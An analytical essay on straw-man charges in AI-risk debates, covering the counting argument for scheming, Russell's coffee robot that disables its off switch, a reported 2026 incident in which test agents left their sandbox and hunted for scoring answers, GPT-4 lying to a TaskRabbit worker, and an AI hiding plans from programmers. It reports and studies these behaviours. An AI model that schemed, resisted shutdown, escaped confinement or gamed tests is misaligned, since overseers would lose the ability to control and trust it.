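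Aikin and Casey offer four rough signs that an improvement to someone's argument has gone wrong. The improved argument is still unlikely to be relevant or successful; it takes time away from more pressing issues; it encourages the speaker to produce more bad arguments; or it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man. In the abstract of *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they describe the difference between good and bad improvements as a guide to the limits of open-mindedness.

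The fourth sign matters most for disputes about AI. Suppose a columnist writes that any intelligent machine is bound to want power, and a critic points out that chess programs don't. Someone who knows the literature then explains that the real claim is that agents with long-term goals would often have reason to seek power, and accuses the critic of attacking a straw man. The real claim deserves an answer, but the columnist didn't make it, and the critic answered the columnist correctly. A steelman does no harm if the person offering it presents it as a new argument and doesn't use it to fault people who were answering the old one.

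### The ideological Turing test

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more practical check, the ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. A critic passes Caplan's test by stating the view so well that the people who hold it accept the statement as their own.

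The test's advantage is that someone other than the critic decides whether the critic has understood. But it is stricter than fairness requires, since the objection about a five-year contract was good even though Sophia had muddled the proposal. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee fairness, because a critic can state a view perfectly and then attack a different one.

Believers can fairly judge whether a critic has stated their claims accurately, but not whether an unwelcome consequence follows from those claims, so they shouldn't have a veto over everything a critic says about them. A large group also needs more than one judge. Grace or Carlsmith would reject a summary of AI risk that Yudkowsky would sign, because it would treat disaster as nearly certain. Critics therefore do better to say which believers their restatement is meant to satisfy.

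### Did Yudkowsky call for violence?

In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine that governments should shut down the development of advanced AI, not just pause it. He called for an international agreement and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, including one in a country that had not joined.

A new dispute over Yudkowsky's article began in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, the attacker had written about 30 messages in the group's online chat. Shapira condemned the attack and invited anyone who blamed the article to a debate. Steven Balik, an investor and writer, accepted.

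Balik said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira replied that the article was about how to enforce a treaty, and that enforcement has to include force as a last resort. Late in the discussion, Shapira thought they had agreed that the article was at most "a minor agitation", but Balik repeated the charge about bombing. When challenged, Balik said only that Yudkowsky had mentioned airstrikes. Calling for airstrikes is very different from mentioning them, and the article came closer to calling for them, because it recommended them under certain conditions.

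"Violence" works here much as "book" did in the job interview. In a wide sense it covers any use of physical force, including force by governments, and a critic can fairly say that the article calls for violence in this sense if other measures fail. A critic who objects that bombing another country's data centre could start a war has understood the proposal and found a serious problem with it. In a narrow sense, "calling for violence" means urging people to attack somebody. The article doesn't do that, and what it does say doesn't imply it. Someone can want governments to enforce a ban on chemical weapons, by force if necessary, without wanting people to attack chemists.

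A critic attacks a straw man when they prove the charge in the wide sense and then draw a conclusion that follows only from the narrow sense. "He called for airstrikes, so he is to blame for the firebomb" is an example. Mismatch and dependence are both present, since the argument would fail if the critic replaced "called for violence" with "wanted governments to enforce a ban by force".

A critic who blames Yudkowsky for a crime has a claim to prove, as a prosecutor does, and is no longer just doubting someone else's. In a trial the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, so Lewiński's rule about settings may not help the critic, even though political debate allows loose language.

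A more careful critic could avoid the problem by arguing that predictions of extinction make attacks more likely, regardless of what the people making them recommend. The critic would not be accusing anyone of calling for violence, so "I never called for violence" would not rebut the argument. Supporting this causal claim would require evidence about what the attackers read and why they acted.

The same standard applies to Yudkowsky's defenders. Shapira described the targets as data centres that violate the treaty, but the article also supported force against countries that never joined it. Force against those countries is harder to justify than force against a country that breaks a treaty it signed, so Shapira's summary is a small iron man that makes the proposal look a little milder than it was. The difference doesn't justify the charge about the firebomb, but it matters to anyone assessing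 the risk of war.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He calls such a system a schemer. The worry matters for premise 3 of the standard argument, because a schemer would pass tests designed to reveal its goals. One reason to expect schemers is the counting argument, which in its strict version runs roughly as follows:

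1. Performing well in training may be a good way for an AI system to gain power later.
2. If so, a system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to perform well, whether it wanted paperclips or digits of pi.
3. A system that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal.
4. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that perform well and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

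Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". He estimates about a 25 percent chance that standard training would produce a schemer, if the system is goal-directed, somewhat better than humans and understands its situation. He also warns that comparing numbers of goals can mislead if we ignore how strongly training selects among them.

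Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody, an argument of the same form that concludes, falsely, that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 questions. A function that gets those 992 right may give any answers at all to the other 99,999,008, so practically all such functions get most sums wrong. If counting were a good guide, the network should have ended up with one of these functions, but it learned to add.

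Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that hopeless networks can be built. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks are often very close to the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope think both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

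Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments of his own, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. It counts functions, meaning complete lists of questions and answers. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network rather than choosing from a list of functions, and many different settings of those numbers can produce the same function. Hubinger compares these settings to computer programs, in which the same instructions can come with any amount of irrelevant padding.

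Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits and leaves 80 free for padding, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement it. Memorising the training examples takes 60 bits, and the remaining 40 determine the answers to everything else. That allows 2⁴⁰ functions that memorise, with one program each. These functions outnumber the general rule by about a trillion to one, but the programs that implement the general rule outnumber those that memorise by the same ratio. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody no longer works.

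Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues in a later comment on the essay that the corrected count still favours schemers. A program that begins "the goal is" and fills in the rest at random is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and a capable schemer would perform well in training whatever its random goal was. This assumes that the system can already plan far ahead and deceive people, and those abilities also add to the program's length. Carlsmith himself guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

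Whether Belrose and Pope attacked a straw man depends on whose argument we compare with their restatement. They quote Carlsmith's words, so the attribution isn't in doubt. The dispute is about whether the restatement matches the original argument.

In his strict version, Carlsmith writes that there are "more" schemers, in quotation marks, but doesn't say how to count them. Belrose and Pope took him to be counting goals as though each were equally likely. This is a plausible reading of an unclear sentence, and they also discuss the hazy version, so by Lewiński's standard they have done nothing wrong. Their essay can still leave a false impression of Carlsmith, because it explains the argument as a prediction of schemers "most of the time" and never mentions his 25 percent estimate.

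Hubinger has a better case. He told them that they would have almost no chance of passing his ideological Turing test, and that he had always meant to count settings of the network. Carlsmith's report, which they were using as a source, provides some evidence for this. It notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm, which is a property of programs. Hubinger's earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, is evidence against it. The talk compares well-behaved AI systems to religious figures. A "Christ" shares our values exactly, a "Luther" follows a text that describes them, and a "Pascal" behaves well for fear of the consequences. Hubinger said there was essentially only one Christ and a huge number of Pascals. A critic in the discussion objected that this makes no sense as a count of settings, because a great many settings would produce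 the same Christ. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk.

Whether the essay restates Hubinger's argument accurately seems to depend on which source we take as stating it. The essay describes the argument in his talk fairly well but misses the one in his later explanation. The two sides agree about the mathematics. A draft of the essay had also blamed the failure on counting functions rather than settings, so the remaining disagreement was about which of these the proponents had been counting.

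The essay was certainly not attacking a hollow man, because Hubinger conceded that some people do make the simpler argument. A commenter has since pointed to the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where they ask why an AI would steer toward anything other than what its makers trained it to steer toward. Their answer, in a heading, is that there are many ways to perform well in training. This is only a heading, but a critic could understandably read it as a counting argument.

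Only some of the essay's criticism depends on its misstatement of the argument, so correcting the misstatement weakens the essay but doesn't answer it. The parody works against a count of functions but fails against a count of programs, so proponents of the corrected argument can fairly say that it doesn't apply to them. The complaint about indifference mostly survives. A count of programs can be used to predict what training will produce only if training selects programs in roughly the way the count assumes, and Hubinger agrees that nobody understands real networks well enough to carry out the count properly.

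The essay's greatest weakness is that it claims too much. Showing that one argument provides no evidence for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely, and putting the probability at 0.1 percent is a strong claim that needs its own support. Belrose and Pope do offer some. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when it saw a chance to escape. But they present these reasons "very briefly" and leave the details for later. They also have a fair reply to the charge that they ignored other arguments, since Carlsmith wrote that most of those arguments rest on some version of the counting argument.

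Carlsmith answered that counting can be useful without assuming that every option is equally likely. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, that is reason enough to consider that Bob might have eaten Chinese food last night, even though nobody thinks he chose a restaurant at random. Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, took the other side in a memo inspired by the draft essay. He worried that activists in Washington were already asking for policies that seemed to rest on unsound arguments.

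*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a position between them. It uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chance is a third if you choose the line's two ends at random, a half if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and a quarter if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning until somebody says how the line is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal. Unlike Belrose and Pope, its author thinks that counting should still give us some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from the way people train these systems.

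A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of counting them. The author replied that of all the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. Evolution produced them anyway, because it was selecting for things that legs are good for. We have to study training itself to find out whether it selects for anything that would keep us safe, and the limited evidence so far is mixed. In one experiment, an AI learned to play a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to get the coin, which is the kind of failure that proponents predict. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this.

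## Does the argument assume an evil or foolish machine?

Two objections draw the straw-man charge most often. One is that machines have no malice, consciousness or urge to dominate, so they have no reason to turn on us. The other is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be too clever to misread its instructions. Both attack an assumption the standard argument doesn't make. But each also has a more serious version, which critics often mix with the weaker one.

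### A will to power

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long complained that stories of AI disaster project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *We’re told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science, he says the "Robopocalypse" is based on an idea of intelligence that draws more on "a Nietzschean will to power" than on modern science.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the case at more length in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection made those aims instinctive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct. They write that intelligence by itself does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". They mention that orangutans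 are clever but largely solitary, and that the females do not seek dominance.

Proponents can accept almost all of this. Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence provides the means to a goal and never the goal itself, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* (2026), Rafizadeh also accuses people of projecting human status-seeking onto machines, but goes further and wonders whether the highest intelligence might favour kindness. Zador and LeCun's reasoning counts against that hope too, since it implies that intelligence brings neither a lust for power nor kindness.

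The disagreement begins with instrumental convergence, the claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it has a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun don't discuss this claim in their article. Their examples are HAL and Skynet, murderous computers from films, and they conclude that we "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover".

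Many people do fear power-hungry robots, so the article isn't attacking a hollow man, and it is a good answer to anyone whose worries come from films. But its conclusion is about accidental takeover in general, including the kind Bostrom describes, and as a reply to him it attacks a straw man. If we replace "machines will have a drive to dominate" with "machines will have goals that power would help them achieve", the point about natural selection no longer works, because a chess program protects its queen even though it never evolved. The only remaining objection is that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". That would answer the argument if it were true, but it just denies premise 3, and the article gives no reason to think we will manage to set the goals we intend.

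### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. A commenter named Elliot Olds complained that LeCun had never addressed the real worry. Olds wrote that a machine told to make money on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it would then stop making money. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, then gave a more exact example.

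Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, the world responds with fixed probabilities, and some outcomes earn a reward. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting coffee always includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

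Suppose the coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the person has a probability *p* of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee. Leaving the person alone is then worth 1 − *p* on average, while pressing the button is worth 1. So the robot presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, however small it is.

This is a decisive reply to the claim that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to protect itself. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the result depends on what Russell left out of the model. Zador replied that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build "protector robots". Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build such a robot without also giving it the guideline that coffee isn't worth a human life. Let *r* be the chance that retaliation stops the robot and *h* a penalty in its objective for harming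 people. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *r* − *h*, so the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *r* + *h*. If *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 5 percent, the robot leaves the person alone even if *h* is zero.

Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have harmless ways to protect itself, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. A forcefield hurts nobody and might provoke no effective retaliation, so *r* and *h* could both be zero and the robot would still put itself beyond human control.

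LeCun told the others that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He thought it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He had five reasons:

1. A coffee robot stops caring about its survival once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Designers would put safeguards into the objective of any very powerful machine.
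3. They would also keep a way of adding more safeguards when unforeseen problems appeared.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent than it is.
5. A specialised machine built only to stop a rogue one would always beat it, given similar computing power.

None of these reasons involves malice, and all of them apply to what proponents claim. LeCun wasn't attacking a straw man in the discussion, whatever one thinks of the article. Someone who quotes the article to show that he never understood the argument, and ignores his later replies, is attacking a weak man.

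The replies vary in quality. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that designers would need too many safeguards to list them all, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI systems before they are safe enough. Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun is a pioneer of modern AI, took Russell to be worried that machines built to fight other machines would have weapons and might be misaligned too. But a robot that wants one cup of coffee has no more use for world domination than a chess player who cares only about the current game, and nobody in the discussion directly answered this point about the delivered coffee.

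LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he and Russell drew opposite lessons from this. Russell took it as proof that a company could put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, because Facebook had done so, while LeCun took it as proof that people notice bad objectives and correct them. LeCun thought their real disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change. Bengio suspected that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. Bengio also feared that more powerful systems would leave people less time to react to a mistake.

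Russell was not entirely fair to LeCun either. In a Vanity Fair interview, he had called the claim that machines would have no self-preservation instinct "simply and mathematically false". The mathematics shows that a machine with a goal has a *reason* to preserve itself, but LeCun had denied only that engineers would build in a *drive*. Russell was still right that LeCun couldn't rule out a takeover just by denying the drive. But he also told the interviewer that a robot sent to fetch coffee would kill anyone who threatened it, which follows only if killing has no downside for the robot.

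According to TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, nobody in the discussion realised that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power would be the best strategy for a real system, or that training would teach it to seek power. In the example, this means asking how large *p*, *r* and *h* are likely to be. We can't determine that from Russell's theorem or from the observation that robots lack testosterone.

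### Do trained systems have the right kind of goals?

LeCun made a deeper objection near the end of the discussion. He said that almost no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and the finished system then did its job "with no regards to the objective". For example, a program that labels photographs has learned from its errors, but it doesn't try to reduce them, so it wouldn't plan to stop people from showing it difficult photographs. Russell's robot, by contrast, searches for the actions that best achieve its objective.

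This objection denies premise 2, that AI systems will pursue goals. To answer it, proponents need to show that training will produce systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes, and that at least some of those outcomes will lie far in the future. Saying that they never assumed malice is not an answer, because the objection doesn't depend on whether machines are malicious.

LeCun added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. This part of the objection is out of date. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The political scientist Yascha Mounk said in a September interview that the agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment but got out and searched the internet for solutions to the test problems. The evaluation group METR found in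 its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

Mounk was interviewing Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford. Kaplan thinks the public has understood the incident through science fiction, and he promised to object whenever Mounk used language that attributed to AI systems "intent that they don't have". He blames OpenAI for a badly designed test. He points out that the thousand or so agents were one program running many times in parallel, with the safety controls deliberately disabled.

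Even if all this is true, it doesn't help the objection much. The agents seem to have "wanted" something in Yudkowsky and Soares's minimal sense, whether we count them as one program or a thousand. They needed neither ill will nor a desire for our "fine wine", Kaplan's example of a goal people wrongly imagine. Kaplan has a stronger point if he means that the agents had no long-term aims of their own. Their goal came from the test, and once the test ended they may have had no further use for Hugging Face, much like LeCun's robot after it has delivered the coffee.

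A columnist for TechCentral.ie, who also discussed the breach in September 2026, mixes the two versions of the objection. The columnist writes that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it "lacks a mind", and that the breach was bad, but not because the agents had "achieved sentience". If having a mind means being conscious, this misses the argument, which doesn't depend on consciousness. But the columnist adds that AI cannot reason and has no model of the world. That would be a strong objection if it were true, because such a system could hardly outwit us, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence. As Rafizadeh mentions, thousands of OpenAI's agents recently worked together to produce a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

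Another critic, replying in Persuasion in 2026 to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence, rejects the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals" and then decide that humanity is "a nuisance to be exterminated". Proponents do believe the first part in a sense, because they expect training to produce goals that nobody intended, so a critic who denies it disagrees with their real position. The second part is closer to a caricature, since proponents usually think humanity would die as a side effect of AI pursuing its goals.

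The critic also describes proponents as fearing that systems will reprogram themselves to adopt new goals. In his 2012 paper, however, Bostrom expects agents to protect the goals they already have. If Miotti did predict that machines would choose new goals, the description is fair to Miotti, but refuting that prediction would not refute Bostrom's argument.

A better way to challenge premise 2 is to examine the evidence for it. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* does this with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari likes to tell. In Harari's version, GPT-4 couldn't solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and lied about having a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire somebody, gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded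 it of the plan when it lost track.

The journalist concludes that GPT-4 didn't come up with "a diabolical plan". Whether the plan was diabolical is beside the point, but who came up with it matters because Harari used the story as evidence of what an AI will do by itself. The researchers had supplied the goal and most of the method. The lie about the vision impairment does seem to have been the model's own, though the journalist explains it as a statistically likely thing for Mary Brown to say. Proponents should answer that explanation, and saying that they don't believe in evil robots wouldn't answer it.

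### Too clever to misunderstand

The other objection concerns intelligence rather than motive. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker sees two contradictions in stories such as the paperclip maximiser. The designers must be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine must be brilliant enough to rewire human brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen has raised the same objection. Richard Loosemore argued that an AI confused enough to misread "maximise human pleasure" would never have become powerful.

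The complaint about foolish designers is similar to LeCun's, and it isn't a straw man, because proponents do predict that designers will fail. They answer that the task is hard enough that clever people will fail at it, and the two sides can argue about how hard it is.

The complaint about the foolish machine, by contrast, relies on the unstated premise that anything that understands our wishes will also try to fulfil them. Without it, a superintelligence could know what we meant and still not do it. Proponents reject the premise, comparing the AI to people who use contraception, who know that sex evolved for reproduction but feel no obligation to reproduce. Similarly, a tax lawyer who understands exactly what Parliament meant by a law is better at finding loopholes in it.

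Proponents also have a reason to expect AI systems to understand what people want without being motivated to do it. False beliefs cause mistakes at many different tasks, so training tends to correct them, but a system with the wrong values can still predict the weather or the economy extremely well. Sceptics reply that trainers can reward good conduct just as they reward correct answers, and can keep doing so in increasing detail. Neither side of this dispute about training has to assume that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions.

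### Did the older writings say something else?

If proponents once believed that AI would misunderstand us, critics such as Pinker might have answered them correctly, and the "it would know but not care" reply would be new. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a related but more careful accusation against Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, about the task in the middle row of this table.

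| Task | What success would mean | View in MIRI's older writings |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The AI can predict what people value | A superintelligence would manage this |
| Specification | People have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would | Hard, according to Barnett |
| Motivation | The AI tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly | Hard |

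Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He says that specifying those values takes more than building an AI that understands them, because such an AI might lie about them or say nothing. But he argues that GPT-4 gives sensible answers when asked which outcomes are good, and usually does what its users mean. In his view, MIRI presented specification as difficult and it turned out to be easier than expected, so MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that we have solved the problem of getting an AI to act on them.

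Some of his evidence is strong. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said "the serious question" was how to ensure that "the objectives we’ve specified are correct". A year earlier, he wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a genie to move their mother away from the centre of a burning building. The genie could grant the wish by throwing her out, because the wish left out nearly everything else the person wanted for her.

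Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. He said Barnett needed to "back up and start over" if he thought he had found evidence that Yudkowsky once expected a superintelligence to struggle to understand humans. This part of the reply is itself a straw man, because Barnett had already written in the post that some people wrongly attribute that view to MIRI and that he did not.

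Yudkowsky's next point does bear on Barnett's claim. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because somebody has to put the right wish into the AI's *preferences*, which is harder when the wish is complicated. In his view, having the wish somewhere in the AI's predictions helps only as much as low-friction ball bearings help in building a perpetual motion machine. If so, GPT-4's good answers leave most of the difficulty unsolved, even if Barnett is right about the history.

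Bensinger went through the quotations one at a time and pointed out that Soares wrote in the abstract of his value-learning paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described an AI built to produce smiles, which speaks good English and asks its programmers whether it can inject people with heroin. The programmers say no. As the AI grows more capable, it works out that they would also object to its altering people's brains, so it hides its plans from them. Bensinger says the machine in the cauldron example likewise knows what "fill" means but has the wrong goal.

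These passages show that Soares's and Yudkowsky's arguments did not depend on a superintelligence misreading its instructions, and that they had said so years before GPT-4. Pinker's objection about elementary misunderstandings therefore doesn't match what they argued in either their older or their newer work.

The passages don't answer Barnett, though. A machine can have the wrong goal because its designers wrote down the wrong goal, and Soares partly blamed the flood on this, writing that Mickey's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". Bensinger's earlier essay on the genie that knows but doesn't care contains the same idea. As Barnett notes, the genie does care about the goal its programmers gave it, but they failed to express what they meant. Bensinger wrote there that an instruction to become friendly "has to actually be coded in to the AI". So the older texts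 do imply that specifying human values was a hard part of the problem, though not the only one.

Bensinger went too far when he told Barnett that MIRI had never considered a function of this kind an important part of alignment. Barnett replied by quoting an Arbital passage that he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value", which "probably solves the whole problem". But the passage also weakens Barnett's conclusion, because giving sensible answers to questions in English is far from being able to rate any physical state of the universe. Soares made a similar point when he warned about extracting preferences. He wanted a method that would keep working as the AI's picture of a human changed from a simple model to a mass of cells and atoms.

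Barnett replies that this standard is unreasonably high and that Yudkowsky didn't always use it. In the essay about wishes, Yudkowsky wrote of capturing "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like the judgements of an ordinary person. GPT-4 represents a good deal of progress on the problem by that standard, but much less by the Arbital one. The texts support both readings, so the fairest verdict is that Barnett is right about the history, but that how much his evidence should reassure anyone depends on which standard an AI system would have to meet.

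A clearer mistake was about when AI would understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote "Well said" in reply to a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them predicted GPT-3 or GPT-4's skill with language so early. Everyone expected a superintelligence to understand us, but an AI that understands us *before* it is dangerous might help make later ones safe. For example, one commenter suggested that people could require AI systems to reason in written English and then read that reasoning.

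Bensinger doubts that GPT-4 adds much help, because an AI could always have asked a human what was good. He seems to underestimate the difference, since a language model could check every step of a plan, while a person would be slow and lack most of the context. But he is right that somebody still has to make the AI act on the answers.

The older illustrations are also partly to blame for critics' misreadings. A reader who encounters a genie that throws someone's mother from a building, or a broom that can't stop fetching water, will naturally think of a machine that doesn't understand what its user wants. Bensinger concedes that the cauldron example "might not be very useful". Barnett later said that he had written his post carelessly and that people had misread it in a predictable way.

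### Knowing without caring

A year after the original post, Barnett restated the point without relying on what MIRI meant by "value identification". He said that people around 2015 worried about an AI that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. Today's language models mostly don't behave like that, because they carry out instructions roughly as the user intended. This is a better objection than Pinker's because it concerns what AI systems do as well as what they understand.

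"It understands but doesn't care" is therefore not enough of an answer. Understanding does not guarantee good behaviour, but that is no reason to think that a particular system doesn't care. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another noted that GPT-4 had learned from human feedback, so it would give answers that pleased people whether it cared about their values or only about their approval.

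Carlsmith takes a position in between. He agrees that an AI could understand what "honesty" means without being honest. But AI systems now learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the systems' goals. This early learning also weakens the comparison with contraception. Natural selection could never have made our ancestors desire "inclusive genetic fitness" directly because they had no concept of it, an obstacle that people who train AI systems don't face.

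A third commenter on Barnett's post thought that current models do care about our preferences, and that the real problem is making powerful models care robustly. Such models wouldn't also care about anything that conflicts with our preferences, and they would behave just as well when given much more freedom to act. The commenter said it would be reassuring to see a language model that nobody could talk into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

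## Did Steven Pinker misrepresent the argument?

Pinker's objection about the foolish machine comes from a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, and proponents have complained about that chapter since the book came out in 2018. The dispute resumed in 2022, when Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about language models. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Shapira lists the terms as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

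Pinker declined to debate on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth, and defended his views in writing instead. Alexander answered with an open letter, and Pinker replied on 23 November with the essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker makes several claims about proponents in these pieces, and Alexander makes some about Pinker. Some of these claims are fair and others are not.

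### The quotations in *Enlightenment Now*

Émile Torres, who writes about existential risk, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in a Salon article that called Pinker's Enlightenment "fake". Torres urged readers to search Pinker's sentences and citations for hidden "or perhaps intentionally concealed" errors. Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True.

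Torres also wrote a critique of the chapter on existential threats. In *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Torres's critique, one commenter particularly thanked Torres for finding the original sources of quotations that Pinker had taken out of context, but thought the critique was too uncharitable to work as public communication.

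Even if Torres is right about every quotation, whether Pinker attacked a straw man depends on how he used them. A critic attacks a straw man if he trims a proponent's words so that they express a view the proponent rejects, and then attacks that view. But if he quotes a worried expert in a way that makes the expert sound relaxed, he misleads readers about who agrees with whom without changing the argument under attack.

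Pinker's main objections also don't rest on quotations. His objection about the foolish machine doesn't address what Yudkowsky and Soares had argued, but that would be true even if he had quoted nobody. Torres's complaint is therefore a reason to check what the book reports about other people's opinions, but it doesn't answer the book's arguments.

Showing that Pinker deliberately concealed something would require evidence about his intentions, because a misleading quotation could equally come from haste. The forum commenter said that writing a nuanced 500-page book about twenty topics to a publisher's deadline must be very hard, and guessed that Pinker was "(mostly) on our side".

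### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In 2022 the argument moved from machines' motives to the idea of superintelligence itself. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson describes an email discussion about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and whether a large enough successor could do all the intellectual work that humans do. Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

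Pinker thought the question rested on a confusion. On Scott Aaronson's blog, he wrote that only someone who thinks of intelligence as an "all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best driver of an autonomous vehicle would also make a good babysitter. He admitted that his intuitions about what large networks could do had been wrong, but denied that the networks were therefore on a path to "omniscience and omnipotence". In his view, GPT-3 was superb at continuing a text because its makers had designed it to do that.

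The New Savanna blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) is sympathetic to Pinker and connects this view with his research on regular and irregular verbs. Someone who has spent years working out the mechanism behind one small mental skill will naturally ask what mechanism is supposed to produce "intelligence" in general.

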